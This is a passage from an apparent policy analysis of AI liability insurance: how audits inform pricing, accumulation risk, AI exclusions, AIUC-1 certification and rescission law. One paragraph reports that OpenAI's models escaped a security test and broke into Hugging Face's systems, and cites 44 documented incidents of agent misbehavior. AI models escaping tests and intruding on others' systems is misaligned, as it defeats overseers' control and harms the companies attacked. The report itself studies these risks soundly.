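The example assumes that the insurer knows how often good and bad companies have claims, but for AI it mostly doesn't. If an insurer covered 100 developers for a year without a catastrophe, each developer's yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 3%. To be reasonably sure the chance was below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 policy-years without a catastrophe. That would take more than 400 years with about seven American developers large enough to need an IVO.

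Insurers have priced risks with little data before. Trout writes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, and this proved roughly right. The government's estimate at the time was one per 20,000 years. The insurers' success shows that expert judgment can produce a usable price, but reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

The cost of a claim is uncertain too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS concludes that "the premium is a guess" when the range is this wide.

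An insurer can price different kinds of AI loss separately. The copyright case against Anthropic, for example, was about how the company obtained books for training, not about false answers from a chatbot. Trout and colleagues suggest basing the price on the known cost of similar mistakes by people. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice should lead to much the same kind of lawsuit as an employee who does.

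### Models that change after the audit

A policy usually lasts a year, but the system it covers may change within weeks. Suppose that halfway through the year, one in ten of the good companies that passed the strict audit installs an update that makes its system as dangerous as the bad companies' systems. The average expected loss among companies that passed rises from $85,000 to $105,000, and the insurer's loss ratio rises from 60% to 75%.

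Old claims data also becomes less useful as AI improves. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

They recommend repeating the tests about every quarter and the full audit every year. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, lists events that should trigger new tests. These include a different model version, new tools, wider permissions, a larger customer base and a serious incident. An insurer could put such a list in the policy and require the buyer to report each event. For a small company, though, repeated tests could easily cost more than the discount.

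### One fault, many claims

Accumulation risk is the danger that one failure triggers many claims at once. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 well-controlled companies $83,333 each, collecting $83 million. If their claims are unrelated, it can expect about 50 claims a year, costing $50 million, and will almost never have more than 70.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and every claim comes from a single fault in it that has a 5% chance of appearing each year. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $1 billion in the other, which is twelve times its yearly premiums. Adding more customers who use the same model would only increase that $1 billion loss.

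Real groups of customers fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. But they think accumulation risk is low for now, or that insurers can control it with exclusions, because most AI systems have narrow jobs. They expect this to change quickly. CSIS is more worried and argues that no insurer has yet priced the risk credibly.

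Both views could be right, since an insurer that excludes a risk doesn't have to price it. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the model. That protects the insurer but leaves the customer uninsured against failures it can do little to prevent.

Auditing each customer doesn't remove accumulation risk, because a fault in a shared model can cause losses at careful companies too. But the audit can record which models and cloud services each customer depends on. Insurers need those records to limit their total exposure to each shared supplier, as Zhu recommends. Insurers also pass on part of the loss through reinsurance, but a reinsurer covering several insurers may find that their customers all use the same three suppliers.

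### Auditors who miss the same thing

Auditors' mistakes can accumulate as well. The strict auditor in the example passes 30% of the bad companies. If its mistakes are independent, about 60 of the 200 bad companies pass each year, and the insurer can plan for them.

But suppose the auditor runs the same tests on everyone, and there is a 30% chance that those tests miss the fault that makes the 200 bad companies dangerous. Each bad company still has a 30% chance of passing, so the correct premium is still $141,000, but now either all 200 pass or none do. If none pass, the insurer collects $102 million and pays $36 million in claims. If all pass, it collects $130 million and pays $136 million, before expenses.

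The insurer might notice that 92% of companies had passed, far more than usual. It could also accept audits from several firms that use different tests, but few organizations can do these audits. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, but this would reduce the danger only if the methods really differed.

### The nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial: losses should happen at random, the largest possible loss should be manageable, the average loss should be moderate, claims should be frequent enough to estimate, and the buyer shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer. Two are about the market: premiums should cover costs but remain affordable, and coverage limits should be acceptable to buyers. The last two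 are that the insurance should be consistent with public policy and the law.

The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in 2025. According to its summary, three stand out as problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, which is the gap between what the buyer and the insurer know.

CSIS reports the Geneva Association's assessment in two ways. In its summary and detailed discussion, CSIS writes that AI fails three criteria, strains five and meets one. In its list of key judgments, it writes that AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it replaces average loss with loss frequency. The first count is the better one to use, because the detailed discussion names the same three failures as the Geneva Association. The exact count matters less than the reasons behind it, because the Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective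 and open to debate.

An audit helps most with information asymmetry, which CSIS calls the most fundamental failure. To fix it, CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs. An audit helps less with the other two. The insurer can cap its payout with a policy limit, however large the possible loss, but this may leave the buyer with far less coverage than it needs. And an audit can't show what a typical claim costs until there are enough claims to count.

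Audits may not yet be good enough to solve even the information problem. In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine wrote that measures of how well companies govern AI were still evolving, and that there was no established certification system for AI itself.

### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance offers the best evidence on whether an inspection can predict claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' claims with their answers to a security questionnaire. According to Reinsurance News, companies that used automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. The result surprised the broker because insurers had mostly recommended other measures, such as multifactor authentication, which asks users for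 a second proof of identity.

If each incident cost the same, a sixfold difference in frequency would mean a sixfold difference in expected loss. That is smaller than the tenfold difference in the invented example, but it would still affect the price a lot.

A later Marsh McLennan study found smaller differences. Companies with strong incident response plans were 13% less likely to have a breach, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). Taking 13% off the invented average loss of $140,000 would cut the premium by about $30,000. ShapeFin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood* reports that, in the same study, the chance of a breach fell a further 10% with each additional 25% of laptops and workstations running software that watches for attacks. The insurer would therefore learn more from an auditor who recorded how widely a company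 used the software than from one who only confirmed that it had some.

These are correlations, and companies that harden their servers probably do many other things well, so hardening may not explain the whole correlation. An insurer can still use a correlation to set a price, as long as it holds for next year's customers. It may not hold if careless companies adopt the measure just to get the discount. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, and the companies reported on their own security.

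Outside scans avoid the problem of self-reporting. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a Marsh McLennan study that compared thousands of companies that had suffered cyber incidents with others that hadn't. It found that 14 of Bitsight's security measures correlated with incidents, though Bitsight sells those measures. Meeting materials from the NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, list similar work by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which compared claims with scans, and by the insurer At-Bay, which used both scans and questionnaires. These studies tested scans and companies' own answers, but none tested whether an auditor's signed certificate predicts claims, which is what AI insurers most need to know.

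A single audit score is unlikely to work for every kind of claim. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that company size, industry and other factors affected claims differently depending on the type of cyber risk, and that the right premium also varied by type. An AI auditor should report separately on data leaks, bad advice and unauthorized payments.

Trout and colleagues argue that careful insurers end up with fewer claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. But Trout and colleagues sorted the insurers by loss ratio, so a gap would appear even if the insurers differed only in luck, and a year with more large claims would tend to widen it. They also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber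 losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This may mean that insurers improved their customers' security or that they chose safer customers, and either would be useful for pricing.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more skeptical. In a 2025 study that CSIS cites, they concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. AI insurers could make the same mistake if they accepted any certificate to win customers.

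### What an underwriter can use

An underwriter is the person at an insurer who decides whether to cover a risk and on what terms. Several parts of an AI audit would help with that decision.

| Part of the audit | How the underwriter can use it |
|---|---|
| Failure rates in realistic tests | To estimate how often claims will happen |
| Worst results when testers attacked the system | To estimate the largest likely claim and choose a limit |
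| Scope, including the model version, tools and permissions | To check that the auditor tested the system the policy will cover |
| Date of the tests | To decide when to require new ones |
| Access the auditor had | To judge how many dangerous systems could have passed |
| Problems still open | To require fixes before coverage starts |

An insurer has to convert a failure rate into an expected loss. Suppose an auditor asks a customer-service agent to handle 1,000 test refunds, and it gets two wrong. If the agent handles 100,000 real refunds a year and each mistake costs $50, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. But with only two mistakes to go on, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, which would put the yearly loss between about $1,200 and $36,000. The insurer might charge for the upper end or ask for more tests. The calculation also assumes that real requests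 resemble the test ones, which won't be true if fraudsters search for requests that fool the agent.

Access matters because even a careful auditor may pass many bad companies if they see only what an ordinary user sees, as most outside assessors did in 2025. An underwriter who knows the auditor's access was limited can treat the result more like a pass from a lax auditor.

A bare pass is hard to price, since it could mean $85,000 of expected loss or $132,000. A test of the underlying model alone isn't enough either because, as AIUC points out, it can't establish whether a particular company's setup, with its own tools and permissions, is under control. AIUC also warns against relying on an AI system's written account of its own reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. Records of what the system did are better evidence. High scores on public benchmarks may also be of little use, because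 once nearly every model scores well, they no longer separate good systems from bad ones.

Insurers would find the opinions that the FRONTIER Act requires especially hard to use in setting prices. An auditor's finding that a developer followed its own safety framework doesn't give an insurer an estimate of how often claims will happen. An IVO can also sign a favorable opinion on a risky model if the model's benefits are large enough, but the insurer pays for the harm and gets none of the benefits. In the invented case, the developer's policy could have an expected loss of $50,000 or $1 million with the same favorable opinion.

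## Which insurers cover AI risk, and which of them use audits?

Only a few insurers test a customer's AI system before they cover it. Munich Re and Armilla do their own testing, and AIUC certifies systems so that other insurers will cover them. Most other insurers don't mention AI in their policies, ask the customer some questions about it, or exclude it.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others. A third group falls under older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" coverage. This is probably the largest group, as Trout and colleagues estimate that it contains more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

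### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional forms that exclude generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from coverage under commercial general liability policies. Companies normally rely on these policies when someone outside the company is hurt.

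National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes the broadest form, CG 40 47, which excludes injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* adds that CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work. If a customer started a fire by following instructions that a chatbot wrote and a manufacturer published, the manufacturer would probably lose its coverage under CG 40 47 but keep it under CG 40 48.

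Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. Berkley's wording applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone might remove coverage. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told Illinois regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion.

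In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to add AI exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for these exclusions in 2026, and lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the companies seeking them. But an approval only lets an insurer add the exclusion. Nobody appears to have published how many policies now contain one, and AIG's statement shows that the number could be much smaller than the number of approvals.

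CSIS also reproduces a table, based on work by the insurance broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those would probably be excluded even without AI, although CSIS treats the table as showing that insurers are retreating. For example, an employment policy doesn't cover patent infringement, whether or not AI caused it.

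The exclusions were still spreading in the second half of 2026. On July 10, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Six days later, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that its own models had broken in after escaping from a security test. Security chiefs who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, CSIS notes, the policy may not cover damage by a company's own agent. The break-in was unusually large, but METR had already documented 44 incidents of misbehavior by AI agents in a May 2026 report, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

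National Law Review expects exclusions to reach professional liability policies and the policies that protect company directors. It also says that courts have not yet tested the blanket exclusions, and that some insurers will charge more for AI risk instead. The broker Willis found that this split had already begun in professional liability. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI toward either express coverage or absolute exclusions.

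Riedenstein argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) that exclusions could push AI companies to adopt clearer safety standards, just as insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped spread multifactor authentication. That would happen only if companies that met the standards could get their coverage back, because a blanket exclusion applies whether or not a company would pass a strict audit.

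### How much the developers can buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon, and CSIS still relied on that report in 2026. That is six times the policy of the developer in the invented case, but it would cover at most 30% of a $1 billion loss. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported limit, from its own funds.

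Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital they are willing to risk, to cover companies that build frontier models. He thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked claims caused by one developer's mistake. This accumulation risk therefore limits how much insurance a developer can buy, even if its safety record is good.

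OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive makes the developer set money aside, which could help victims if the developer went bankrupt. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, all the money is the developer's own.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the payroll company in the earlier example had paid $500,000 for its AI agent under similar terms, it could recover at most $500,000 of its $6 million loss. Major developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, which they promise to cover for their business customers. For most other losses, a company that builds on someone else's model must bear the risk itself or find an insurer that will.

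### Insurers that test the system

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a measure of how well the system should perform, and the policy pays if it does worse. For example, if a lender's tool should catch 95% of faulty mortgage applications but catches only 90%, the policy could pay without anyone having to prove negligence. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures a real mortgage-screening tool, which the insurer evaluated itself. The company covers both businesses that build models and those that use them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

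This is the most direct use of a test result in AI insurance, because the test can measure the same thing the policy covers. Munich Re also has little reason to overrate the system, since it pays if the rating is wrong. Its American subsidiary HSB began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected customers' boilers and paid when one exploded.

Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers, which pay the claims. It sells through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, with backing from Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, according to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* in Insurance Business. Its policies cover AI systems that underperform, give false answers or break regulations, with limits of up to $25 million.

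Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before offering coverage and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It has drawn on more than 500 evaluations. It refuses some risks regardless of test results, including medical diagnosis and mental health applications. Armilla uses its tests to help decide whom to cover, but their effect on the price is not public.

### Insurers that don't

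Testudo began selling coverage in January 2026, in partnership with MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Its policies cover medium and large companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Testudo bases its underwriting on records of past AI lawsuits. These records can show which industries and uses attract lawsuits, but not whether one bank's chatbot is safer than another's. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the data "still thin".

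CFC, a London specialist insurer, added express AI coverage to seven of its product lines in June 2026. The change mainly settles whether an ordinary policy covers an AI error. Neither CSIS nor Rosanes mentions an audit requirement. Beazley, another London insurer, makes applicants answer questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them. Cyber insurers once relied on similar questionnaires, but many applicants who said they used multifactor authentication had not set it up properly.

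AXA XL has offered a generative AI extension to its cyber policy since October 2024, but only to companies that develop or run their own models. Several insurers also sell technology companies a standard errors and omissions policy with an AI clause added. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, these insurers base the price on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as they would for any software company.

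Insurers have a reason not to examine their customers' systems more closely. If an insurer finds a weakness and does nothing about it, the customer may sue. Customers are also wary of closer examination, because the insurer could use what it finds to dispute a later claim.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit given by CSIS | Who assesses the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance below an agreed level | None given | Munich Re |
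| Armilla | Underperformance, false answers, regulatory violations | $25 million | Armilla |
| AIUC | Errors and data leaks by AI agents | $50 million | AIUC and an outside auditor |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | None given | Apparently nobody; it uses lawsuit data |
| CFC | AI losses under seven ordinary product lines | None given | No audit reported |
| Beazley | Its ordinary policies | None given | The applicant, by answering questions |

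### AIUC's standard

AIUC depends on audits more than the others do. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR.

AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC updates it every quarter. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes how a company gets a certificate:

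1. The company chooses which of its agents to put forward.
2. AIUC compares the agent with the standard and helps the company fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with simulated misuse, such as attempts to make it leak data or take unauthorized actions.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist agreed with an interviewer's guess that the fee ranges from five to six figures.

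Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited. BSI, the British standards body, now also audits controls for AIUC-1, and Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says the auditor must review an agent's code, configuration and logs, which is far more access than most outside assessors of frontier models had in 2025. But AIUC, not the auditor, runs the test attacks on the agent, and the results are probably what an insurer most wants to know.

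Schellman stresses that it assesses but never advises, which protects its independence. AIUC both helps a company repair its agent and tests the repairs. Rules for financial auditors restrict combining advice with auditing because auditors may be reluctant to criticize their own advice.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser identifies two other weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. That company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the certificate.

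According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about failing. Still, an insurer relying on the certificate would need to know whether a failed test suspends it.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to buy insurance based on AIUC-1. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), published on February 11, announced a policy covering the company's voice agents, which answer customers' calls and make sales, among other jobs. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice and false answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. Customers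 like ElevenLabs buy coverage for the three to five risks that worry them most.

ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed all 417 tests in a category, their true failure rate for that kind of attack could be as high as about 0.7%. Neither company published the number of failures, the policy limit or the premium.

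It is also unclear how much the tests reveal about any one customer's agent. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use, so AIUC ran about one test for every 500 of them. The agents share a platform, but each customer adds its own instructions and connections to other software. ElevenLabs customers can get their own certificates, and one that built an agent for property inquiries got its certificate in four weeks.

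The two companies' announcements mention only "leading insurers". Insurance Thought Leadership reports that the policy is on Beazley "paper", meaning that Beazley issues it and owes the claims, and Mindgard also names Beazley as a partner. This evidence that Beazley is the insurer is fairly good but second-hand. Beazley may have passed some of the risk to reinsurers. The evidence that AIUC is not the insurer is much stronger, because its founders have said so.

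### One company, several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. The companies it certifies pay it, which Zeltser compares to borrowers paying credit rating agencies.

The Cognitive Revolution's host, an investor in AIUC, raised this comparison with the founders. Kvist said that Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani explained that AIUC would be a managing general agent, and that insurers would pay it based on their profit from the policies. If losses were large, AIUC would earn little or nothing, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working with it.

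This is a better incentive than a rating agency has, but AIUC's stake is much smaller than the insurer's. AIUC's terms are not public, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AIUC earns $600,000 a year as its share of an insurer's profits, and its future business with that insurer is worth another $5 million. A careless company applies for a certificate. AIUC would keep $50,000 of the fee after costs, and the insurer would charge $200,000 for a $50 million policy.

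If the company has a 5% yearly chance of a claim that uses up the policy, AIUC should turn it away. The claim would cost AIUC $5.6 million, an average of $280,000 a year, far more than the fee. But if the chance is 0.5%, AIUC's average loss is only $28,000 a year, so it profits from issuing the certificate even though the insurer's average claims would be $250,000, more than the whole premium. The founders' reply therefore works for agents that are likely to fail soon, but much less well for rare, very large losses.

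AIUC's financial incentive to keep its standards strict has other limits. A company can get certified without buying insurance, and AIUC then loses only reputation if there is a failure. AIUC also loses nothing extra when harm exceeds the policy limit. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, according to TBPN Digest. A start-up whose investors already expect losses may not change its standards much when a bad year wipes out its commission.

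Kvist's favorite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers funded because they were paying for electrical fires. But UL tested products and earned no commission on fire insurance, whereas AIUC earns income from certificates and also earns more as more policies are sold.

The insurer is probably the strongest check on AIUC because it has the most to lose. It can demand full test results, repeat some tests or refuse to cover a certified company. Neither AIUC nor Beazley has said publicly whether the insurer does any of this. LawAI wants compulsory insurance because it would put insurers' own capital behind assessments of AI developers. That benefit would shrink if insurers accepted certificates from a firm with far less money at stake.

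AIUC also benefits when companies remain liable, because a company that can't be sued has little use for liability insurance. Dattani criticized California's SB 813 for not making the companies that create risks bear them, and warned against safe harbors with "too many free passes". The argument is sound, but it also protects AIUC's market, which a developer presumption like Ohio's would shrink. Auditor immunity wouldn't shrink it, because developers would need as much insurance as before.

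### Promised discounts and published evidence

At its launch, AIUC said that the cost and availability of its insurance were "tied directly to audit results" (Gallin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*). Goldman (2025) wrote more cautiously the same day, in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that systems that passed the audit "could" get better terms. AIUC has not published a price list, an average discount or a comparison of premiums before and after certification.

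The ElevenLabs policy is evidence that an audit can help a company get coverage, which may matter more than a discount if ordinary insurers are excluding AI. The policy provides no evidence about price. Insurance Thought Leadership had not seen anyone publicly demonstrate that test scores predict how often claims happen or how much they cost. It quotes a June 2026 report in which Gallagher Re concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

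The market is also tiny. Insurance Thought Leadership describes total premiums for dedicated AI liability insurance as "immaterial". Deloitte projects up to $4.8 billion in yearly premiums worldwide by 2032, while Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, about 100 times as much.

Claims are scarce too. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, but that figure covers losses of any kind, not claims on specialist policies. None of the specialist sellers appears to have published its claims record, so outsiders can't yet check whether certified companies have fewer claims than others.

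### Business errors and catastrophes

The specialist policies suit ordinary business mistakes. A $25 million limit would cover the payroll company's $6 million loss four times over, if the policy included that kind of error. Small mistakes, such as wrong refunds and leaked records, should also be common enough for insurers to learn from them within a few years.

AIUC's $50 million limit would cover 5% of a catastrophic loss of $1 billion, and its founders planned to start with risks such as privacy and security. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards. For the worst cases, such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, they expect other arrangements to be necessary, including a fund shared by developers, bonds that pay out after a disaster, and government support. Their scenario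 for a severe event, which is not a forecast, involves $100 billion in direct losses, more than 300 times OpenAI's reported coverage.

AIUC-1's society requirements address some of these dangers, including cyberattacks and threats to national security. But according to Zeltser, a company can meet requirements in this area with documents alone. So AIUC's audit provides the weakest evidence about the harms for which AIUC and its insurers have the least money at stake.

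Insurers' current audits also have little in common with those the FRONTIER Act would protect. AIUC and Armilla test particular products for errors that their policies cover, whereas an IVO would judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards were adequate against disasters that almost nobody insures. No insurer has publicly linked a frontier developer's coverage to an outside safety assessment. If an IVO misjudged a catastrophic risk today, insurers would lose little, because most of the harm would fall on the developer and the people hurt.

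## What happens to the insurance when an attestation is wrong?

An insurer that relied on a wrong attestation usually still has to pay the claim. It may be able to cancel the policy if the customer lied, or refuse to pay if the customer changed the system and broke the policy's terms. If the auditor was careless, the insurer can try to recover the money from the auditor after paying. The FRONTIER Act would remove this option for catastrophes, although insurers have had little success against security assessors even without such a law.

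### The customer gave false information

An insurer prices a policy based largely on what the applicant tells it. A false statement in an application is a misrepresentation. If the truth would have changed the insurer's decision or its price, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. The insurer then returns the premium and owes nothing, even for losses that have already happened. States differ on whether an honest mistake is grounds for rescission. In Illinois it can be, if the mistake was material to the risk.

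In July 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court to rescind a cyber policy it had issued to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), the manufacturer's chief executive and the person responsible for its network security had signed a statement that it used multifactor authentication to protect administrators' access. The policy took effect on April 4, and a ransomware attack followed in May. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had used multifactor authentication only on its firewall.

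The company gave in within weeks, so no judge ruled on the dispute. On August 26 both sides asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. They agreed that it would cover nobody for any past, present or future claim.

Travelers could have checked before it sold the policy. Hackers had broken into the company in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, and the company disclosed the attack when it applied but told Travelers its security had improved. An outside audit might have found the gap in time. CSIS lists whether "claimed risk controls actually exist" among the things insurers can't see about companies using AI.

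Rescission also hurts people who had no part in the lie. Suppose the developer in the invented case hid a test result from both its auditor and its insurer, and the insurer rescinded the $50 million policy after the $1 billion loss. Victims could then collect only from the developer's own funds and the auditor's $30 million, or from the developer's funds alone if the auditor were immune. Some states restrict the rescission of compulsory insurance, such as car insurance, after an accident, but no American law appears to require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

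An attestation can make rescission harder. A company that signs a statement about its own controls is responsible for that statement, but a company that submits an auditor's certificate has truthfully told the insurer that it holds one, even if the auditor was wrong. An insurer that accepted certificates instead of asking its own questions would therefore give up some of its power to rescind. The insurer would be safer if it asked for the certificate and also had the developer sign a statement of the facts the auditor relied on.

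### The system changed after the audit

If a statement was true when the customer made it, a later change to the system doesn't allow the insurer to rescind the policy. American policyholders generally must correct an application if the facts change before the policy begins. After that, they usually have no duty to report extra risk unless the policy requires it. Insurers therefore add conditions, which the policyholder must meet to be paid.

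Fire insurers have used such conditions for generations. New York's standard fire policy of 1943, which many other states copied, suspended coverage while anything the owner controlled or knew about increased the danger. A shopkeeper who began storing gasoline in a clothing store could lose coverage until the gasoline was gone. An AI policy could likewise suspend an agent's coverage when it gains new permissions and restore the coverage after someone tests the agent.

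Requiring developers to report updates quickly can reduce the insurer's losses. In the invented case, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year. Suppose the developer releases an update the day after a quarterly test, and the update raises the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 2%. If the insurer finds out at the next test, it will pay an average of $250,000 over those three months, five times what it expected to pay for the whole year. If the developer had to report the update within two weeks, and coverage then stopped until a new test, the average cost would be about $38,000.

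The FRONTIER Act would give insurers a starting point for such conditions. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write detailed criteria.

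However, the insurer might not learn that an IVO had withdrawn an earlier favorable finding. The IVO's supplemental report would go to the Under Secretary, the developer and any state attorneys general who had signed up to receive it. The bill requires a published summary and redacted copy only for the regular assessment reports. An insurer could still find a favorable report on the developer's website months after the withdrawal.

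A policy could solve this by requiring the developer to forward every supplemental report. A developer that withheld one and then renewed its policy based on the old report would risk rescission.

### The auditor was careless

If the developer was honest and kept to the policy's conditions, the insurer has to pay even though the auditor missed the fault. It can then use subrogation to take over the developer's right to sue the auditor. Insurers "stand in the shoes of the insureds" (Law360, 2026), so any weakness in the developer's claim, such as a liability cap it agreed to or a filing deadline it missed, normally applies to the insurer too.

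An insurer can also sue in its own name for negligent misrepresentation if it relied on the auditor's report. The developer's contract wouldn't limit that claim, but the insurer would have to show that the auditor owed it a duty under the rules on financial loss described earlier.

Two recent rulings about data breaches show how much the contract matters. In the first, Zoll Medical bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's customers. Fusion's insurer, Axis, took over Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda and lost. According to Claims Journal (2026), the federal appeals court in Boston held in November 2025 that Zoll could not shift its loss to Barracuda because the two had no contract. Fusion did have a contract with Barracuda, but its claim failed because it had not put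 a clause limiting Barracuda's liability into its own customer contract, as Barracuda required.

In the second case, insurers including Travelers had paid nonprofits' costs after a ransomware attack on Blackbaud, which stored their donor data under contract. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court let the insurers sue Blackbaud over all the breaches of contract together. The ruling only revived the lawsuits, and Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers’ Subrogation Claims* (2026) notes that Blackbaud can still rely on any caps in its contracts later.

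A developer's insurer would be in a similar position to Blackbaud's opponents, because the developer hired the auditor. The payroll company in the earlier example has no contract with the auditor, so its insurer's position would be more like Axis's. That insurer would probably have to sue the developer instead, or argue that the payroll company belonged to the limited group entitled to rely on the report.

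### The Trustwave suits

The closest precedents for suing an AI auditor involve Trustwave, a Chicago security company. It assessed whether businesses followed the payment card industry's data security standard, which card companies such as Visa and MasterCard require.

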